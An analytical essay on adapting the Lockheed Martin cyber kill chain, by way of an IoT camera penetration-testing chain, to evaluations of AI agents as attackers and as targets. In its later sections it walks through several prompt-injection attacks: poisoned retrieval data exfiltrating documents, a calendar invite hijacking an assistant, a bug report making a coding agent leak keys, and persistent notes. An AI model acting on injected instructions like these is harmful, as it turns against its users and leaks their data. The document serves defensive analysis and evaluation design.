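# Can the cyber kill chain used to test home cameras structure evaluations of AI agents?

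## The cyber kill chain and the two kinds of AI agent evaluation

The cyber kill chain is a model that divides a computer intrusion into seven stages, from the attacker's first research on a target to the final theft or damage. Three analysts at the American defence company Lockheed Martin published it in 2011 to help organisations defend their networks. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses, later used the stages to plan their work and applied them to consumer devices such as home cameras. Since 2025, researchers have also adapted the model for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and reading the results.

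The kill chain may not carry over from home cameras to AI agents. Its stages are based on a decade of espionage through email attachments, and it was built to stop intruders rather than to grade a test. Whether the stages can structure an evaluation of an AI agent depends on what each one means and which side of the attack the agent is on.

### From military targeting to network defence

"Kill chain" began as a military term. US targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon for it, engage it and assess the result. It is called a chain because a failure at any step stops the whole process. The US Air Force's main concern was speed. The CyberWire's *Cybersecurity first principles intrusion kill chains* reports that General John Jumper told the service to shorten its chain from hours or days to under ten minutes.

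Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, used the chain to help defenders find a step where they could stop an enemy's attack, whereas the Air Force had used it to complete its own attacks sooner. They focused on the "advanced persistent threat", a trained and well-funded group that spends years trying to get into the same organisations. They argued that ordinary incident response rested on two assumptions that failed against intruders who used flaws no vendor had yet patched: that the response starts after the break-in, and that the break-in came from a flaw someone could have fixed.

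To illustrate their seven stages, suppose a thief wants the tax records that a small accounting firm keeps for its clients.

1. Reconnaissance is the research and selection of targets. The thief reads the firm's website and learns which accountant takes on new clients.
2. Weaponization joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to a remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the machine) in a file fit to send. The thief builds both into what looks like a scanned tax form.
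3. Delivery is the transmission of that file to the target. The thief emails it, posing as a prospective client. Email attachments, websites and USB sticks were the routes that Lockheed Martin's response team saw most often between 2004 and 2010.
4. Exploitation is the moment the intruder's code runs. The accountant opens the form, and a flaw in the document reader does the rest. The definition also covers cases where the weakness lies in the person, who runs the program because the email asked for it.
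5. Installation puts a backdoor on the machine, which gives the intruder persistence: a hold that survives beyond one session. The accountant closes the file and goes home, and the thief can still get in the next morning.
6. Command and control is the channel through which the intruder keeps directing the machine. The infected computer contacts a server that the thief runs, and from then on the thief can issue instructions by hand.
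7. Actions on objectives are whatever the intruder came for. The thief finds the tax records and copies them out. An intruder may also use the first machine as a stepping stone to others, which security specialists call lateral movement.

The order of the stages is part of the kill chain's definition. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that intruders can act on their objectives only after passing through the first six stages.

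### What the stages were for

The main practical tool in the 2011 paper is a table. Its rows are the seven stages, and its columns are six things a defender can do, taken from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the accounting firm, a wary employee might detect the delivery and a filter might deny it. A software patch denies exploitation. A firewall rule can deny the outgoing connection that command and control relies on, and a decoy system can deceive an intruder who has reached the last stage. An empty cell marks a gap where the defender could spend money. Even the paper's own sample table leaves the "destroy" column blank.

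A defender does not need to fill the whole table, because blocking any one stage stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues support this with three emails that reached Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first, on 3 March, went to five people, discussed a coming aerospace conference and carried a PDF that exploited a known Adobe flaw a week before the patch came out. The second came the next day with a different subject but the same sender, exploit and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated. It had a new sender, new recipients, the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft and the defenders. But it came through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same backdoor, which would have connected to the same server. The defenders had learned those details from the earlier emails, so they stopped the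 third on delivery.

The case supports the argument well because it shows that reusing tools can give an attack away even when the exploit is new. But Lockheed Martin's analysts picked it from their own files, and the intruders were careless about reusing tools. The paper doesn't measure how often intruders reuse that much, and instead gives an economic reason for reuse, which is that new tools cost money.

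The paper does contain something like a score. In a worked example, an intruder tries in December, March and June, and each stage of each attempt is marked by whether the defenders had a way to block it, only a way to detect it, or neither. These marks grade the defence. They give an intruder no credit for partial progress, and they do not record how difficult a stage was or distinguish between two intruders who both stopped at delivery. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still describes the model as a way to identify and prevent intrusions. An evaluator who awards an AI agent points for reaching "exploitation" is therefore putting the stages to a new use, which is legitimate but requires scoring rules from another source.

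Investigators have also found the stages useful for studying an attack after it happened. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) applied them to the theft of data on as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, and traced the start of the attack to outside the company. Healthcare Law Insights' *Business associates first step in a breach kill chain* (2014) recounts that the attackers may have emailed malware to a Target supplier, Fazio Mechanical Services, at least two months before the main breach, and that files on Target's public supplier pages let them map its internal network. IBTimes UK reported that Target later failed to act on automated warnings that someone was installing malware and on others that showed the route by which the data would leave. The stages work well for sorting these missed chances. They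 are less help in deciding whether a step belongs to an attack on Fazio or one on Target, because the delivery to Fazio was only the way in to a second intrusion at Target.

### The objections

That difficulty is part of the oldest complaint about the model, which is that it pictures malware crossing a boundary from outside to inside. Hutchins and colleagues do write that the intruder must "develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary". An employee who copies the tax records already works inside that boundary and has a password, so he doesn't need the first six stages. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy, who spoke about insider threats at the FBI, as saying that the model is excellent for external attacks but does not really work for insiders. Cloud computing blurs the boundary further, because it is hard to say where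 the inside begins when a firm keeps its records on rented servers that it shares with other customers. A master's report from Royal Holloway, *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model* (2022), counts this among the model's greatest shortcomings, because the seven stages have no procedure for incorporating a new kind of system.

The other standard complaint concerns order. Microsoft notes that attackers no longer follow every stage, and the Royal Holloway report describes a case where the sequence breaks down. An attacker gets into one machine on a company's cloud network, maps the surroundings, and moves to a second machine, which reveals a part of the network that was invisible before. The attacker then maps that part and moves again, repeating the cycle for as long as the attack lasts. The seven-stage chain puts all of this in its last stage, "actions on objectives". The same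 report observes that the first six stages may pass quickly while the last can take as long as five years, so six of the seven stages may cover only a short part of an intrusion.

Some of this lopsidedness was deliberate. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to catch intruders before the break-in, so they described the early stages in most detail. Because the order of the stages is fixed, a defender who spots the command channel can also infer that delivery, exploitation and installation have already succeeded, and go back to look for their traces. This inference assumes that the intruder went through every stage, but one who logged in with a stolen password has left no malicious email to find.

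Muller's *Cybersecurity in practice* (2024) raises a less technical worry. It examines how the kill chain gives practitioners predetermined categories of threat, and how these shape what they recognise as a threat at all. A test built around the seven stages carries the same risk, because it may miss damage that an agent does in a way that fits none of them.

### Two replies: more stages, or no fixed order

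One reply to the critics is to keep the chain but lengthen it. Paul Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain in 2017 with the Dutch security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, in a master's thesis that used a Russian hacking group as its case study (Pols, in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*). He found many variants of the kill chain in the literature, some with different types of stage (*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling*). His own has 18 phases, which Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* divides into three groups: initial foothold, network propagation and action on objectives. Theaspect of the chain that answers the critics most directly is the middle group, which covers the attacker's movements inside the network. The phases are ordered, but an attack can skip some of them.

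MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, instead dropped the kill chain's order. Its ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have done, sorted into tactics, which are goals such as obtaining passwords, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the catalogue and the kill chain complementary. ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion, while the kill chain uses ordered phases at a higher level. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks, and the October 2026 release added techniques that focus on AI or use it.

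ATT&CK is also more closely tied to testing than the kill chain is. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain that it grew out of exercises on a heavily monitored section of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to find them. The attacking team drew its scenarios from the catalogue, and the defending team used it to measure progress. Strom and colleagues call imitating known attackers in this way adversary emulation, and distinguish it from red teaming, in which testers pursue a goal without copying any particular group. They consider high-level models such as the kill chain good for understanding an attacker's broad goals but poor at conveying individual actions or how one action leads to another.

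Finer categories have problems of their own, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge. They warn against treating the ATT&CK catalogue as a checklist. Looking up a computer's network settings is a listed technique because attackers do it, but technicians also do it every day. An attacker who deletes files may be covering tracks or destroying data, which are different tactics in ATT&CK, and an observer who sees only the deletion cannot tell which. Anyone who tries to assign each tool call in an agent's record to a stage will face the same difficulty.

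### Agents, tools and injected instructions

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions it can call, such as a shell for running programs, a calendar, or the lock on a front door. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, gives developers a common way to make these connections, so a tool's maker doesn't have to build a separate one for every agent.

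This loop has a weakness that conventional software mostly lacks. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of emails as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions where the model will read them, which is called prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive through a document, web page or tool result that the agent opened while working. Such an attack can work without malware, and the user may have typed nothing unusual.

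### The agent as attacker and the agent as target

The thief in the accounting firm example could be an AI agent. The agent would study the website, prepare the file, send the email and, if the attack succeeded, copy out the tax records. The kill chain would then describe the agent's own actions. An agent-as-attacker evaluation measures how well an agent can carry out a cyberattack. Testers may give the agent a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that it solves by finding a hidden string, or place it in a cyber range, a simulated network where it can attempt a whole attack. They often score the agent by the steps it completes. A step is one milestone in the simulated attack, such as gaining a particular password, and a single stage of the kill chain may contain many steps.

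Suppose the accountant has the agent instead, and it reads incoming mail, files documents and answers clients. The thief sends an ordinary-looking form containing a few lines of text that ask the agent to forward the client records to an outside address. The chain now describes what someone else does to the agent. The thief still does the reconnaissance and the delivery. The exploitation step is less clear, but it most naturally begins when the model starts to follow the thief's text. The agent then sends the records through the email account the accountant gave it, which is a permitted route. An agent-as-target evaluation tests whether an outsider can turn an agent against its user in this way. It usually measures the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's intended action happens.

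The two evaluations can use the same stage names, but completing the stages means opposite things in each. An agent that gets through all seven as an attacker has shown skill, whereas an attack that gets through all seven against an agent shows that the agent or the software around it failed to resist. A very capable agent may do badly in the second evaluation because it carries out the injected instructions competently. A figure such as "60 per cent reached exploitation" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether the agent was the attacker or the target.

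The standard objections also apply differently to the two kinds of evaluation. An agent attacking a simulated network faces much the same conditions as a human intruder, so the objection about order matters most. The agent may alternate between exploring the network and moving through it, or skip a stage because it found an exposed password. For an agent under attack, the objection about boundaries is more serious. The accountant's assistant already has a working login inside the firm, which makes it similar to the insider whom Reidy thought the kill chain could not describe. It is also uncertain whether installation and command and control have any counterpart when the whole attack consists of one email and a reply that does what the email asked.

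In a real attack, an AI agent can be both a target and a tool, as when someone hijacks it and then uses it to attack other systems. An evaluation of such an attack has to specify whose actions it counts at each stage.

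## How a kill chain was used to test a home camera

Home cameras belong to the "internet of things" (IoT), everyday devices such as light bulbs, plugs and doorbells that connect to a network and usually to a phone app. In *PETIoT*, Bella, Biondi and colleagues (2023) presented a kill chain for penetration testers who examine these devices. They wanted to know whether existing kill chains could guide this work and how much they would have to change. They demonstrated their own version on the TP-Link Tapo C200, which cost about €30 and was then the best-selling home camera on Amazon Italy.

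### Why seven stages became six

The changes follow from how the tester gets access to the device. Bella and colleagues distinguish physical reach from logical reach. With physical reach, the tester holds the device and can try all its connections, such as Ethernet, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. With logical reach, the tester can reach the device only at an address, so the test is usually narrower. In both cases, someone has already chosen the target and made it available. A tester who first had to break into the home network would be testing the network instead of the camera.

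Most of Lockheed Martin's seven stages lose their purpose under that assumption. Reconnaissance no longer includes choosing a target, only gathering information about a known one. Weaponization is redundant because the same basic tools work on many devices. Delivery is also unnecessary, presumably because a tester who can already reach the device doesn't have to get a file across a boundary. Installation and command and control don't apply because the tester plants no software and so has nothing to operate remotely. Actions on objectives happen during exploitation, because a tester who intercepts the camera's video to prove that a flaw is real already has what an intruder would want.

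That leaves information gathering and exploitation, to which Bella and colleagues added four stages. In experiment setup, the tester prepares the device, and in vulnerability assessment, the tester looks for flaws to try out during exploitation. In traffic analysis, the tester works out which messages pass between the device, its app and the manufacturer's server. They included this stage because an IoT device depends heavily on its app and server, which most kill chains neglect. The last added stage is fixing, because a penetration tester's report has to explain how to repair what the tester broke. They present this combination of attack and defence as their main novelty. The 2011 paper also listed defences for each stage, but those were measures for a network's owner, whereas PETIoT makes repair part of the tester's job.

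PETIoT is a work plan for a tester, whereas Lockheed Martin's 2011 model lists things an intruder has to do, so blocking one of them stops the intrusion. Some PETIoT stages, such as setting up an experiment and repairing the camera, are not things an intruder needs to do. A PETIoT session can also continue after a stage fails. Bella and colleagues accept, for example, that traffic analysis may not succeed against advanced encryption. Neither model has a rule for scoring how far an attack got.

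### The test of the Tapo C200

The first of PETIoT's six steps is experiment setup. The tester installs the device in realistic surroundings and may also take it apart to obtain information that it would never transmit, such as a private encryption key. Rapid7's *Flashrom to Hexedit to Root* (2025) describes an invasive exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants altered the software stored in a smart camera's memory and gained full control of the camera. In the C200 test, the researchers left the camera intact and connected it by Wi-Fi to a phone running TP-Link's app and to two computers. One computer intercepted traffic, and the other ran video players from other companies, which some owners prefer because they can show several cameras at once. The attacker was therefore inside the home network from the start.

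The researchers began gathering information in a black-box session, meaning they had no inside knowledge of the camera. They scanned it to learn which services it offered and watched its traffic. They also ran Nessus, a program that checks devices for known flaws, and it found none.

Traffic analysis produced two diagrams of the camera's messages. When an owner watches through TP-Link's app, the app logs in and agrees on a key with the camera, which then encrypts the video. If the owner uses another company's player instead, the camera sends the video unencrypted.

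In the vulnerability assessment, the researchers used this picture to identify three previously unreported flaws. The camera did not filter incoming messages, so an attacker could overwhelm it. It encrypted its motion alerts, but every alert was 523 bytes long, so an eavesdropper could recognise one without reading it. The third flaw was the unencrypted video.

Exploitation tests whether an attacker can use a flaw in practice. An intensive Nessus scan made the camera crash and restart, which confirmed the first flaw. To test the second, the researchers pointed the camera at a suburban street overnight in June 2021 and counted the 523-byte messages at ten-minute intervals. The count fell between 11 pm and about 3 am and rose again towards morning. They report that the count matched movements in the camera's recording, such as a car passing at about 12:05 am. They argue that a burglar could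 use the same method to learn when a house is empty. This is plausible, but they tested the method on one street for one night and give no error rate. For the third flaw, they intercepted a video stream and rebuilt it as a playable recording.

The researchers rated the flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that gives a score from 0 to 10 based partly on how an attacker gets in and what the victim loses. The crash scored 6.5 and the motion leak 5.4, both medium severity. The video flaw scored 8.8, which is high severity.

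In the last stage, fixing, Bella and colleagues prefer repairs that remove a flaw, and warn the user when that is impossible. They proposed message filters against the crash, alerts of random length against the motion leak, and encryption for the video. They could not change the camera's firmware, its built-in software, so they built only the encryption, using a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, placed between the camera and the rest of the network. When they intercepted the encrypted stream, they could no longer rebuild the video. They offer this fix only as a proof of concept, because each camera would need its own Raspberry Pi and the fix assumes that an attacker cannot get between the Pi and the camera. According to the paper, TP-Link acknowledged all three flaws and fixed them in a firmware update.

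### Whether the chain found the flaws

TP-Link's response is good evidence that the flaws were real, but it is harder to tell whether the chain helped anyone find them. *Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing on IP cameras* (Biondi, Bognanni and Bella, 2022) had already described the same three flaws, along with the 523-byte alerts and the Raspberry Pi fix, without naming a kill chain. Bella and colleagues say that PETIoT developed over years of work on printers, internet phones, a smart speaker and several cameras, and that it guided the earlier C200 test as well. But if they drew the chain partly from this experiment, it is not surprising that the chain fits the experiment well.

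The two accounts of the crash suggest that the researchers put the steps in a neater order afterwards. In the account by Biondi and colleagues, the vulnerability assessment covers the motion alerts and the video, and the crash appears only under penetration testing, as a result of the scan. PETIoT, the later paper, first says that the traffic diagrams showed the camera had no filter, and then that the scan exploited this gap. Yet it also says that the researchers could not determine the root cause of the crash.

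PETIoT also places Nessus in two stages, under information gathering when it scans for known flaws and under exploitation when it crashes the camera. A single scan can therefore fit one stage by its purpose and another by its outcome.

The severity scores also vary. Biondi and colleagues scored the unencrypted video 6.5, and a year later PETIoT scored the same flaw 8.8. PETIoT assumed that an attacker could also replace or discard the video, although the experiment showed only that an attacker could watch it. Three of PETIoT's four authors wrote the earlier paper, so even a largely unchanged team can rate the same flaw quite differently depending on what it assumes the attacker would do next.

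The test also missed a more serious flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2021-4045* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a weakness that gives an attacker full control of the C200 without a password. It affects firmware up to version 1.1.15, including version 1.0.16, which the researchers tested. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2021-4045* (2022) lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Bella and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and explain that it became public about a year after their experiments, so their scanners could not have recognised it. But the researchers had found their other flaws by hand, and their manual search missed this one too. PETIoT tells testers to look for weaknesses at every level of a device's hardware and software, but completing its stages did not ensure that they found this flaw.

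The paper demonstrates the whole chain on only one device. It doesn't compare testers who used PETIoT with testers who didn't, and its conclusion that the chain saves time is based on the group's experience rather than measurements.

Later work is some evidence that PETIoT is useful beyond one camera. Bonaventura, Esposito and Bella (2023), in *Smart Bulbs can be Hacked to Hack into your Household*, applied it to a TP-Link bulb and found four flaws. The same three researchers used it again in *A case of smart devices that compromise home cybersecurity* (2025), which reports four previously unknown flaws across six Tapo devices. But Esposito and Bella helped write PETIoT, so these studies do not test how well it works for people who did not design it.

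Findings from one device may not apply to another, even within a product range. In *The IoT Breaches your Household Again*, Bonaventura, Esposito and Bella (2024) tried six attacks on five Tapo devices. All six worked on the three lighting products, and four worked on the smart plug. Only one worked on the C200 camera, because it encrypted its connection to the app.

### When an intruder wants to stay

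Bella and colleagues recommend PETIoT for testing a device within its network environment, and a simplified Lockheed Martin chain for intruding into a device. They left installation and command and control out of PETIoT only because their tester planted no software, so by their own reasoning the simplified chain would have to keep both steps.

Other camera tests show what those two stages would cover. In Rapid7's *Smile! You're on Candid APT* (2017), a penetration tester logs in to a company's security camera with the factory password and sets it to contact an outside computer every 15 minutes. An intruder who did this could return months later and use the camera to attack the rest of the company's network. The demonstration achieves persistence using only the camera's default settings and existing programs, without a software flaw or imported malware. In a student dissertation, *Internet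 of Things Hacking* (2023), Javed used a more conventional method, building a backdoor into the firmware of a Wyze home camera that gave access to its folders of video and audio.

These are demonstrations rather than records of real break-ins, but they weaken the case for dropping the two stages from every camera test. A burglar can learn when a house is empty by monitoring the camera's network traffic, while someone who wants lasting access to the network needs to keep control of the camera. The stages worth testing therefore depend on the attacker's goal as well as the type of device.

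### The same camera tested with AI assistance

The closest comparison with the PETIoT test is evilsocket's *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), a security researcher's account of a weekend project on the same camera model. The researcher expected to find little in the latest firmware and wanted to see how far AI could help.

The researcher began with the camera's code rather than its traffic, downloading the firmware from TP-Link's open online storage and decrypting it with keys that TP-Link had published. AI models, including Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet 4, then helped explain what the program's functions did and replace meaningless labels with descriptive names, until the code read almost like the original. The researcher still decided which parts to pursue.

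The firmware contained a private key that protects some of the camera's connections, so an attacker on the same network could decrypt them. The author also reported four numbered flaws. Two allow an attacker to crash the camera. Another lets an outsider move it to a different Wi-Fi network without logging in, and the last reveals nearby Wi-Fi networks, which an attacker can use to work out where the camera is. About 25,000 of the cameras were directly exposed on the internet, so attacking them would not require access to the home network, which the PETIoT test had assumed the attacker had.

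PETIoT's categories fit this test only loosely. Its example of an invasive setup is taking a device apart to get a private key, but evilsocket got the key from a download. PETIoT also reserves source code for white-box sessions, in which testers have inside information, whereas evilsocket, an outsider, used AI to get something close to that view from a public file. Traffic analysis played little part, and the test ended with a report to TP-Link instead of a fix built by the tester. Evilsocket published the findings after 150 days, one day before the company issued its advisory.

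The post doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because nobody repeated the work without it. The AI was also assisting the author, an experienced researcher, so the work didn't test what an agent can do alone.

The author reported one of the flaws as a way to crash the camera and made little attempt to find out whether it could do more. TP-Link's *Security Advisory on Vulnerabilities in Tapo C100, Tapo C200 and Tapo C520WS*, as updated in April 2026, lists the flaw under the same catalogue number but describes it as a way to take complete control of the camera. It rates the severity at 8.7, compared with 7.1 in the original post. With complete control, an attacker could go on to install software on the camera and direct it, which a crash does not allow. If testers score an attack by the furthest stage it reaches, the score therefore partly reflects how long they kept trying.

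Automation can also go further than it did in either C200 test. *IoTFuzzSentry* (2025) presents a tool that sends altered versions of ordinary messages to a device and checks the replies. The tool found exposed login details and live video in D3D and Ezviz cameras. It generates its own test messages, so it can find flaws that a scanner such as Nessus would miss because it has no entry for them.

### From testing cameras to testing AI agents

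No published study appears to have applied PETIoT to AI agents. The closest is *ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026), which presents a group of AI agents designed to test IoT devices. It discusses PETIoT as related work but organises the agents by the phases of MITRE ATT&CK. One agent plans the attack without running any tools. Other agents each specialise in one phase and record their results where the whole group can read them. If one route fails, the planning agent can try another or move to a different device.

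Like PETIoT, the design skips target selection because the client gives the agents a list of devices with their makes and software versions. But it includes several activities that PETIoT removed. The agents prepare attack code, which resembles weaponization, and open a remote session on the device, which resembles command and control. They then try to gain full administrator rights. PETIoT's shorter chain therefore suits only some tests, even of home devices that a client has handed over.

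Pironti and colleagues plan to try the system on a camera, a smart plug and a gateway that passes messages between devices, all with known flaws. They will measure how often the agents succeed, how much text the models process, and how long the agents take to run their own code, open a session and gain full control. Their experiments were still under way when they published, so there is no evidence yet that the design works.

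*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) does report results, though not from a real camera. One agent scanned the target and planned the attacks, and another carried them out. The targets were IoTGoat and Metasploitable2, two deliberately vulnerable practice systems. The agents succeeded in 95 per cent of 260 runs, and most of the ten types of attack took less than two minutes on average. Six of the ten required a password, so the planning agent had to put the attacks in a workable order. The kill chain describes this kind of dependency, although the agents did not follow its seven stages.

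The success rate is weak evidence of whether the agents could have matched the camera researchers. Swinea and colleagues gave the planning agent the results of a search through a public database of known exploits, and the targets were easy by design. The three C200 flaws were not in any database when the researchers found them. The experiment usefully measures how reliably agents can select and carry out known attacks, but finding new flaws is a different skill.

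In both studies the agents are the attackers. PETIoT would need a different adaptation to test an AI agent as the target, in place of the camera. Some of it would fit well. An evaluator usually has direct access to the agent, as the tester had to the camera, and an agent's tools and incoming documents deserve the same attention as a camera's app and server. The case for leaving out the installation and command and control stages is weaker. It holds for an agent that forgets everything after each task, but an agent that saves notes for later sessions could also save an attacker's instructions.

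## Published kill chains for attacks on AI agents

Since September 2025, several companies and research groups have published kill chains in which an AI agent is the target. These kill chains differ in how much of Lockheed Martin's model they keep. Only some include a stage that PETIoT left out, for attacks that outlast a single session.

### NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain

The chipmaker NVIDIA published its AI Kill Chain in September 2025 to help developers protect applications built on language models. *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages (recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact) and lists defences for each. Its example is an invented attack on an application that uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, the application searches a database of company documents and passes the most relevant ones to the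 model along with the question.

In the recon stage, the attacker reads the application's documentation, experiments with the application, and learns that its database holds valuable documents behind access controls and that it also collects comments from a developer forum. In the poison stage, the attacker posts a comment containing hidden instructions, and the application copies it into the database. In the hijack stage, another user asks about the subject of that comment. The application retrieves the comment together with internal documents, and the model follows the hidden instructions by encoding the documents into its answer. In the impact stage, the user's browser displays the answer, which causes the browser to send the encoded documents to the attacker's server. The attack persists without further action by the attacker, because the comment stays in the database and later questions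 can set off the same theft.

The attacker does not need to defeat the access controls, because the application fetches the documents for somebody else. NVIDIA uses the stages much as Hutchins and colleagues did to find several places where a defender could stop the attack. If the application had handled forum comments in a separate call to the model, the model would have had no internal documents to encode. Stripping web addresses from the answer would also have blocked many thefts of this kind, even after the hijack succeeded.

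NVIDIA adds a loop, called iterate/pivot, for agents that plan their own work. An attacker who has hijacked such an agent can poison more data sources through it, replace its goals, or make it fetch new commands each time it runs. The loop partly addresses the criticism that kill chains show each stage happening once, when real intrusions repeat stages. But NVIDIA's example, a document-retrieval application, handles every question in the same fixed sequence, so it doesn't use the loop. NVIDIA describes the loop only in general terms, although it is the part of the model that deals most directly with autonomous agents.

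### The promptware kill chain

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University, Tel Aviv University and Harvard have developed a longer chain. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a misleading name for these attacks, because it describes only how an attacker gets in. They call the whole attack "promptware", meaning text, images or audio that an attacker designs to work as malware by misusing an application's model and permissions. The term excludes conventional software flaws, even in AI applications.

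*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) set out five stages in January 2026. Less than four weeks later, a revision with the same title (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) added two more, reconnaissance and command-and-control, for a total of seven. For example, suppose again that the accountant has an AI assistant and that the thief sends it a form.

1. Initial access starts when the attacker plants the instructions and ends when they enter the model's context, the text it works from. The thief emails the form, and the assistant opens it.
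2. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions tell it to refuse. The thief words the form so that sending client records outside the firm seems permissible.
3. Reconnaissance uses the model to find out what it can reach. The assistant checks its tools and finds that it can open the tax records.
4. Persistence keeps the instructions alive beyond one session. The assistant saves a note telling it to copy future client forms to the thief.
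5. Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions later. The note sends the assistant to a web page where the thief posts new orders.
6. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, users or applications. The assistant includes the instructions in its emails to clients, whose own assistants then read them.
7. Actions on objective are what the attacker wanted. The assistant emails the tax records to the thief.

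Most of these stages are optional. An attacker who already knows the application can skip reconnaissance and write instructions for the later steps into the form. The attacker doesn't need to jailbreak the assistant if the form contains only requests that it would carry out anyway. A single theft doesn't require persistence or lateral movement.

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe an attack from earlier research on Google's assistant. The researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user without their knowledge. The essay classifies the move from the calendar to Zoom as lateral movement, and the fact that the invitation stayed in the calendar as persistence. The attack involved no reconnaissance and no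 command and control.

Command and control has two preconditions. The attacker's instructions must persist, so that the agent goes back for new orders, and the application must fetch untrusted data from the internet, so that those orders can reach it. If the accountant's assistant saves notes but cannot open outside pages, it can only repeat what the original form told it to do. If it can browse but forgets everything after each task, it will not go back to the thief's page. In either case, the attacker has no way to attempt command and control. A test result that records only "no command and control" would not distinguish this from an assistant that resisted an attempt.

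The preconditions apply only to control through prompts. An agent that can run programs may install ordinary malware, which connects to the attacker itself and persists without the model. Brodt and colleagues treat this as conventional command and control, because the attacker used the model only to get in.

The change from five stages to seven is a reason to be cautious about counting stages. An attack that used four of the five stages in January would use four of seven in February, unless the same attack also included one of the new stages. The paper uses such counts to compare 36 published incidents and studies, so the choice of stages affects the trend it reports.

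### Two shorter chains

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, July 2026) proposes a six-stage chain for agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol. The stages are reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration (getting data out). In trust building, the attacker behaves normally so that later requests attract less attention. Narayan and colleagues describe their model as the promptware chain with two stages added before injection, but it also lacks separate stages for persistence and for command and control. They have designed a monitoring system around the chain but have not yet built it.

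*The AI Kill Chain*, by the security company Pillar Security, compresses the chain much further. It argues that an attacker can combine reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery in one piece of content, such as a prompt, file or web page, and that exploitation can begin as soon as the model reads it. Pillar describes its chain as having four steps but names only three: initial access, execution, and a "hijack flow" in which the model makes one tool call after another. The fourth appears to be the resulting impact. In Pillar's example, a programmer asks a coding agent to open a bug report that contains an attacker's instructions. The agent then reads a file of passwords and keys, encodes them and sends them to the attacker, without anyone approving any of these actions.

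Pillar's claim is accurate about what the target receives, which may be a single bug report, but less accurate about the attacker's work. The attacker still has to learn which agents read bug reports and write instructions that will work on them, and in NVIDIA's example that research takes up a whole stage. To measure how hard the attack was, a tester would need to count this preparation as well as the single event that reaches the agent.

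Pillar also treats the chain of tool calls as command and control. This stretches the term, because an agent following fixed instructions doesn't need a channel for receiving new ones.

### What became of the seven stages

The table compares the four models with Lockheed Martin's. It matches stages by what happens in them, because the same name can cover different activities. Some matches are judgement calls, especially for exploitation.

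| Lockheed Martin's stage | NVIDIA | Brodt and colleagues (promptware) | Narayan and colleagues (ChainWatch) | Pillar Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Kept | Moved to after entry; optional | Kept; trust building follows it | Merged into initial access |
| Weaponization | Merged into poison | Merged into initial access | Dropped | Merged into initial access |
| Delivery | Kept, as poison | Kept, as initial access | Merged into injection | Merged into initial access |
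| Exploitation | Kept, as hijack | Merged into initial access and privilege escalation | Merged into injection and escalation | Kept, as execution |
| Installation | Kept, as persist | Kept, as persistence; optional | Dropped | Dropped |
| Command and control | Moved into the iterate/pivot loop | Kept; optional | Dropped | Merged into the chain of tool calls |
| Actions on objectives | Kept, as impact; spread to other systems moves into the loop | Kept; lateral movement becomes a separate stage | Kept, as exfiltration; lateral movement becomes a separate stage | Kept, as impact |

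All four kill chains keep a final stage in which the attacker gets something, and all include some way for the attacker's text to reach the AI model. None keeps weaponization as a separate stage. Writing instructions in ordinary language requires much less assembly than building a malicious attachment, although the wording may still take many attempts.

### Reconnaissance after entry

Reconnaissance is the first step in Lockheed Martin's chain but the third in the promptware chain, where the AI model carries it out. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may not know which application will open the page, but the model usually has a description of its tools. The attacker can therefore instruct the model to check what it has access to and choose its next action accordingly.

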